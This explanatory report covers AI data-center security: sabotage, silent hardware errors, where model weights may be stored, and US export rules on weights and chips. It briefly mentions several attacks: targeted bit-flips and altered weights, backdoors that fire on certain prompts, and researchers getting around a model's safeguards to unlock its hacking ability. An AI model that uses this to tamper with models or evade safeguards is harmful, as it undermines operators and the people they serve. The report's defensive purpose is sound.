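Better security raises the risk of physical attack. Rivals learn how far a project has come by spying on it, and can slow it discreetly by hacking it. A network built to the SL5 Standard is supposed to prevent both, which would leave a worried rival with less information and only the most violent options. Weights should still be protected, since criminals would otherwise get them too, but the risk of attack favors some form of inspection that doesn't expose them.

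Defenders of deterrence by sabotage can answer that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government cautious. The Gulf strikes support them on one point, by showing that cheap weapons can permanently disable data centers. But the targets were commercial sites in small countries within easy range, and Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. States seem more likely to be tempted to use sabotage than to be restrained by the threat of it.

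A site that only runs inference should be a poor target under this doctrine. The model has already been trained and other copies exist, so destroying the site removes computing capacity without removing the capability. But it is hard to prove that a site only serves customers, because the same accelerators can run AI research the next day, and Brookings counts inference for research as part of developing frontier models. RUSI notes that militaries can't reliably tell whether an enemy is using a given cloud site, and a rival would have the same trouble telling a chatbot's servers from ones running automated AI research. An operator of open models has less to hide and could let inspectors in more easily. A site that serves a military could still become a target in an ordinary war.

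### Wrong answers without an alarm

Faulty chips can make arithmetic errors that produce no error report, a problem engineers call silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson attribute much of it to defects that the manufacturer's tests miss.

The harm an error does depends on where it falls. In a common 16-bit format, changing one bit of a weight can turn 0.5 into 32,768, which may well produce gibberish. Changing a different bit turns it into 0.5005, which nobody will notice. Accidental errors hit bits at random, but a saboteur can look for the few that do the most damage or that affect only certain topics.

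Faults and sabotage are hard to tell apart because nearly every symptom has an innocent explanation:

| What the operator sees | Innocent cause | Hostile cause |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator gives errors with any model | Defective chip | Tampered firmware |
| Errors follow the weights file to other machines | Damaged or badly converted file | Deliberately altered weights |
| Errors on certain prompts, on every machine | Ordinary flaw in the model | Backdoor |
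| Errors on many machines after an update | Software bug | Tampered update |

Hardware in a large AI data center fails every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so staff will normally assume, correctly, that a failure is an ordinary fault. This makes it easier for a patient saboteur to go unnoticed. Patterns across machines are more informative than any single error. If 1 accelerator in 1,000 is defective, and the defects are spread at random across 139 racks of 72, the chance that at least one rack contains three or more is under 1 percent. Three in one rack would therefore justify an investigation, though the cause might be a bad batch or poor cooling.

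Since weights don't change during inference, a server can recalculate the hash of the weights in memory every few hours and compare it with the original. This detects altered weights but not faulty arithmetic. To detect faulty arithmetic, the operator can run the recomputation check described earlier on a second machine that loaded its own verified copy of the model. If both machines used the same corrupted file, their outputs would match and the check would miss the error. Guo and Tomlinson cite Google's combination of software checks, hardware screening and redundancy as an example of how to handle silent errors.

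Random rechecking takes time to find rare faults. If a chip spoils 1 answer in 10,000, a 95 percent chance of catching it takes about

3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 checks

or 3 million answers if the operator rechecks 1 percent of them. That is good enough for a chatbot. Where one wrong answer could do serious harm, as with a drug dose or a military plan, the operator should recompute every answer before anyone acts on it.

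When a check fails, the operator should take the machine out of service and load the model elsewhere from a verified copy, whether the cause is a fault or an attack. It should save the machine's firmware and logs before repairing or returning anything, because a routine replacement could destroy the only evidence of an attack.

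## Choosing where each kind of model may run

An operator with data centers in several countries can keep the models worth stealing where it has the most control and run the rest wherever power is cheap or customers are close. Brookings framed the policy question similarly in August 2026, assuming that some advanced AI infrastructure will be abroad and asking which workloads may go to which countries and on what conditions.

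Brookings sees four dangers in building data centers abroad. Thieves or saboteurs may get into the site. The host country's law may let its government demand data or change how the site operates. A country that relies on foreign sites gives their hosts leverage in a dispute, because moving a data center is slow and expensive. And the site may be within range of an enemy, as Amazon's Gulf data centers were in March 2026. Brookings doesn't yet say which countries are acceptable for which models. It plans to work that out in further papers over nine months, so an operator choosing sites now has to decide for itself.

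### Comparing places

| Place | Who usually runs it | Whose government can give orders | Who can touch the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned site at home | The developer | Home | The developer's staff and contractors |
| Rented cloud at home | A cloud company | Home | The cloud company's technicians |
| Allied country | The developer or a cloud company | Host, and the operator's home country | Local technicians, and officials with a legal order |
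| Riskier country | Often a local partner, sometimes a state-backed one | Host, and the operator's home country | Local technicians, and the host government's engineers if it wants the model |

Brookings expects the risks to depend on whether a large US cloud company or a foreign company runs the site. A US company can choose the technicians, although they are still subject to local law. If a state-backed partner runs the site, the people guarding the servers work for a government that may want the models stored there.

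Legal orders differ from break-ins because they require the operator's help. An operator can't hand over a decryption key it doesn't have, so keeping the key service in the home country protects stored weights against a foreign court. It protects a running model less, since a trusted execution environment may not withstand a government that can open the server. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own intelligence laws, and some countries require certain data to stay within their borders.

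Being close to users matters less for text than people often assume. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second. If 15,000 kilometers of cable separate a user in Abu Dhabi from a server in Virginia, the round trip takes

2 × 15,000 ÷ 200,000 = 0.15 seconds

while a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second takes 10 seconds to write. The delay is more annoying in a voice conversation. It also adds up for an agent that keeps consulting a database in the customer's own building, because 200 such steps would add 30 seconds. Training is much less dependent on location, as Brookings points out, so nearness gives no reason to train abroad.

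### Keeping frontier weights at home

Brookings lists slow grid connections, permits, shortages of skilled labor and local bans among the obstacles to building data centers in the United States. If domestic data center space is limited, the operator should give it first to the model that most needs protection. An open-weight model takes up the same space and gains no secrecy from being there.

Theft risk points the same way. Suppose that running a model at a riskier site raises the chance of a theft by 2 percentage points a year. For the hacking model in the earlier example, with a loss of $60 million, that costs

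0.02 × $60 million = $1.2 million a year

which a new market could easily repay. For a model whose theft would do $40 billion of harm, it costs $800 million a year. The 2 points are invented, but no plausible figure would make the second model cheap to send abroad. The developer would bear only a small part of that harm, so its own accounts might still favor the foreign site.

The main objection is commercial. An American operator whose Gulf site serves only Kimi K3 is selling access to a model that any local company can download. A bank or hospital that can't legally send its records abroad couldn't use the operator's best model, and might settle for a rival's.

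The other worry is influence. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* reports that supporters of the 2025 chip deals thought the deals would tie Abu Dhabi and Riyadh to American technology and keep them away from China. For chips, the threat of a Chinese alternative looked weak at the time. Malaysia had announced a purchase of 3,000 Huawei accelerators, while the United States was reportedly ready to let the UAE buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. The argument is stronger for models, because Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind.

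Customers don't need a local copy of the weights to use a model. Most can send requests to the United States and get answers a fraction of a second later. Keeping the weights in the United States mainly risks losing sales to customers whose data can't leave their own country, and a closed sub-frontier model hosted there may satisfy some of them. Keeping frontier weights in the United States therefore seems the right default, while the best place for a sub-frontier model depends on how far ahead of public models it still is.

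The war with Iran has also changed the economics of building data centers in the Gulf. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE, compared with two years in the United States, according to a model that Just Security cites. With a six-month construction delay, 10 percent higher building costs (excluding the computers) and war insurance, the expected return falls below that of a US site. An operator would then have little financial reason to accept the extra risk unless it needed to be near Gulf customers.

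### The US rules on weights and chips

Since 2025 the US government has tried several ways of controlling where advanced models and chips go. Most of them no longer apply.

| Measure | Effect on siting | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Licenses for exporting the most capable closed weights, none for open ones | Never enforced, formally rescinded in November 2026 |
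| Chip approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Security and reporting conditions on the buyers | Replaced for approved UAE buyers by license-free access in July 2026 |
| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | A license for any foreign access to two models | Withdrawn |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Licenses for chips in foreign data centers that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |

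The Diffusion Rule is still worth reading because it was the only one of the four to set public security terms for weights abroad. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. The text, preserved in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required a license to export these models' weights to any country, but it didn't stop developers from publishing the same weights.

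A note in the rule also exempted some closed models. Officials were to estimate how many operations it would take to train a model that matched the best open-weight model on an average of common benchmarks. A closed model trained with fewer operations needed no license. For example, if the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ was exempt.

This resembles the test for whether weights need protection, but it is worse in two ways. An average of benchmarks can hide a large lead in hacking. The note also relied on the number of operations instead of the closed model's measured abilities, so a developer with unusually efficient methods could have trained a frontier model below the threshold and exported it freely.

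Who ran a site mattered more under the rule than where it was. The United States and 18 other countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, made up a favored group. Commerce would normally refuse a license to send weights to a company from outside that group. But a company from inside it could keep controlled weights at its own facilities in most other countries, including the UAE, if the facilities met these terms:

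- compliance with FedRAMP High, which an outside assessor had to confirm every year
- no windows in server areas, and either guards on patrol or intruder detection with a 15-minute response
- storage of weights on dedicated machines that held no other organization's data
- a limit on how fast data could leave through each interface, based on what the interface needed for its work
- staff vetting and an insider-threat program

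If an interface was fast enough to let out the weights within six months, it also had to be a narrow one that did a specific job, such as inference. For a 1-terabyte model, that means any interface faster than

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds = 63,000 bytes per second

which is the text output of about 180,000 of the users in the earlier example. Any popular service would have crossed that line.

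These terms amount to roughly RAND's SL3 with parts of SL4. They were weakest against the host government. The vetting rules barred people who had worked for the governments, militaries or intelligence services of Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. But they did not bar former officers of the host's own intelligence service, who might be the most likely spies at a site in the Gulf.

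The rule also limited how much computing power companies could place abroad. Those with its broadest authorization could put at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the favored group of countries, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies with this authorization had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Foreign customers could still use the models remotely.

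On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements took effect, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the export category for model weights. An operator can still copy the rule's security terms into its contracts with foreign partners.

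### Security terms in the Gulf deals

The deals announced in May 2025 reportedly gave the Emirati company G42 a fifth of the UAE's 500,000 chips a year, with the rest going to US companies operating on the same 5-gigawatt campus. The two governments left the most important security questions open. Just Security's 2025 article found no public information on who could use the data centers remotely, what physical and network security the chips would need, or how the United States could punish a violation.

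Some commentators proposed "data embassies", in which US law would apply to data stored on foreign soil. This would help against a court order if the host respected the agreement, but it wouldn't stop a host that decided to break it. Just Security raised the possibility that Gulf governments would one day try to seize the chips.

The first large approvals came in November 2025, when the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to receive 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors. The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the public can't tell whether they would protect model weights.

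Since July 2026, the UAE's government and approved companies have been able to receive advanced chips without a license, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The approved companies include certain US AI companies and two Emirati ones. The Emirati companies must become US companies by April 6, 2027 or apply again to keep their status. Other buyers in the UAE still need licenses.

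Just Security's July article criticized the change because the earlier security conditions had depended on those licenses. Without the licenses, the US government has less information about Gulf sites and less authority over them, which may make weights there harder to protect. The limits on Chinese companies' remote use of UAE data centers also ended with the licenses. A developer considering a Gulf site therefore can't assume that an export license has imposed good security on its partner. It has to write its own security terms and send its own people to check that the partner meets them.

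### When remote access counts as an export

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models' full hacking ability. Anthropic considered the flaws minor and common to other companies' models, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) recounts. Because the company couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, it switched both models off for everyone.

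Two weeks later Commerce let selected US organizations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce then withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic said that Fable 5 would be available worldwide again the next day.

The order was legally unusual. Commerce had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and Congress was still considering a bill to give Commerce the power to control such use. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using rules about foreign military intelligence to restrict all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Because the order was withdrawn, it remains unclear whether Commerce could issue another like it.

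The episode weakens the argument that foreign customers can always rely on remote access. A hospital abroad can lose access to a model overnight, even if the model is secure on a US campus. A copy in the hospital's own country wouldn't have helped, because the order covered foreign access anywhere, but an open-weight model on local machines would have kept running. An operator that serves foreign customers should have such a model ready as a fallback. It should also be able to tell which users an order covers, so that it doesn't have to cut off everyone.

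### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The newest rule controls chips rather than models. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, is meant to stop companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on chips they rent abroad. A seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center outside the United States that supplies such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

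A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each number. An Nvidia H200 manages about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 15,832, and the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758 chips

That is small for a modern data center. Sites that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already supplied more than this amount have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license.

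The rule also appears to restore some of the license requirements that the July change removed. The UAE's license-free access doesn't override restrictions based on what buyers do with the chips, and the new restriction is one of these. An approved Emirati company that rents thousands of chips to a Chinese laboratory should therefore need a license again. The rule doesn't affect the security of weights stored in the UAE.

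Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips too, because the Commerce Department thinks resale to China is more likely there. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. In those countries, as under the Diffusion Rule, the operator's nationality can matter more than the data center's location.

### One operator with three sites

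Suppose a US developer owns a campus in the US, rents a cloud region in Europe from an American company, and shares a campus in the UAE with a local partner that supplies the building and technicians. The developer offers a closed frontier model, an older closed model that still beats every public model at hacking, and Kimi K3. No US export category now covers model weights themselves, so the assignments below are based on risk, not law.

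| | Domestic campus | Rented European region | Gulf campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | Runs here at SL4 | Remote access only | Remote access only |
| Closed sub-frontier model | Runs here at SL3 | Runs here if the region meets SL3 | Remote access only |
| Kimi K3 | Runs here if there is room | Runs here with baseline protection | Runs here with baseline protection |

At home, the frontier model gets isolated storage, a hardware cap on outgoing data and regular attempts to steal it. Serving foreign customers from there puts little strain on the cap. If 100,000 people in the Gulf each receive 30 kilobytes of text a day, they add

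100,000 × 30 kilobytes ÷ 86,400 seconds = 35 kilobytes per second

to the outgoing traffic. Images or video would be another matter.

The European region needs the most negotiation. The sub-frontier model should run on dedicated servers with confidential computing, and the developer should hold the key at home and release it only for planned restarts. The insider-threat program that SL3 requires must cover the cloud company's technicians. If the cloud company won't agree to that, the model stays in the United States. The contract should also require the cloud company to report any government demand for access, where the law allows it.

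At the Gulf campus, the developer needs only the baseline protections and backups in another country. Administrators there shouldn't have accounts that work at the other two sites. Otherwise a spy could use the least protected campus to get into the best protected one. The developer should also keep its most valuable unpublished serving software at home and run a public alternative in the Gulf, accepting somewhat higher costs.

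The November rule applies to the two foreign sites, whichever models they host. Suppose that each of them uses 500 H200s for Chinese customers. One site's total is 7.9 million units, under the threshold. If the two sites share work, they count together:

2 × 500 × 15,832 = 15.8 million

and new chips for either may need a license. The developer could avoid this by running the two sites separately, or by serving fewer Chinese customers.

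### When a public model catches up

Suppose that in March a new open-weight model passes the developer's older model in a general ranking. The older model's weights should stay where they are for now, because its lead was in hacking. In June, independent testers find that the open model hacks as well as the older one, and in July the developer's own tests find that the older model no longer leads in biology or AI research. Its weights then become an ordinary trade secret. SL2 is enough for them, and the developer may send them to the Gulf if the campus there meets that level.

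The developer should first check whether the older model shares its architecture with the current frontier model, since a thief could then learn unpublished methods from it, and whether it has memorized private training data. Either would be a reason to keep the model at home. A decision to run it elsewhere can't be reversed after someone has copied the file.

The developer may find little point in sending the old model. If the open model is just as good, Gulf customers can use that instead, and the developer doesn't have to guard anything secret there. Exporting the old model makes sense mainly for customers who have already built their software around it.

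The launch of a new frontier model doesn't have the same effect. The previous model is no longer the developer's best, but it may still be months ahead of anything public, so it stays at SL4 until tests show that its lead has shrunk. Further training can also raise the level of security a model needs. If a security company in the Gulf trains Kimi K3 into a much better hacker than any public model, the result no longer belongs in the open-weight row, and the campus may be the wrong place for it.

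### When one site hosts both kinds

The European region in the example runs a secret model and a public one. The two can share a building, but the operator has to secure everything they share to the standard of the secret model. That includes the administrators' network, the servers' management processors and the tools that install new software, so it is usually cheaper to share less.

The network exit is the most important thing to separate. Suppose that the operator also serves an open video model from the region, which sends out 1 gigabyte per second. If the closed model uses the same exit and a thief can misuse 1 percent of the traffic, a 1-terabyte file gets out in

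10¹² bytes ÷ (0.01 × 10⁹ bytes per second) = 100,000 seconds

or 28 hours. With its own exit, the closed model can have a tight cap while the video service sends as much as it likes.

Closed and open-weight models also need separate machines. A customer who rents a whole server could tamper with its firmware, so servers rented this way should never move into the closed model's group, even when that group is short of capacity. Technicians who look after only the open models don't need access to the closed model's racks, and locked cages or a separate hall can keep them out.

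Automatic backup and recovery systems can override these assignments. Many cloud services copy stored files to another region as a backup, or restart a failed service wherever there is room. If the European region went down, software that wasn't configured with the assignments might start the sub-frontier model in the Gulf. The developer can prevent this by having its key service refuse requests from any site that isn't on the model's approved list. An encrypted file might still end up in the wrong country, but nobody could run it there without the key. Kimi K3 needs no such restriction and can restart anywhere customers' data is allowed to go.
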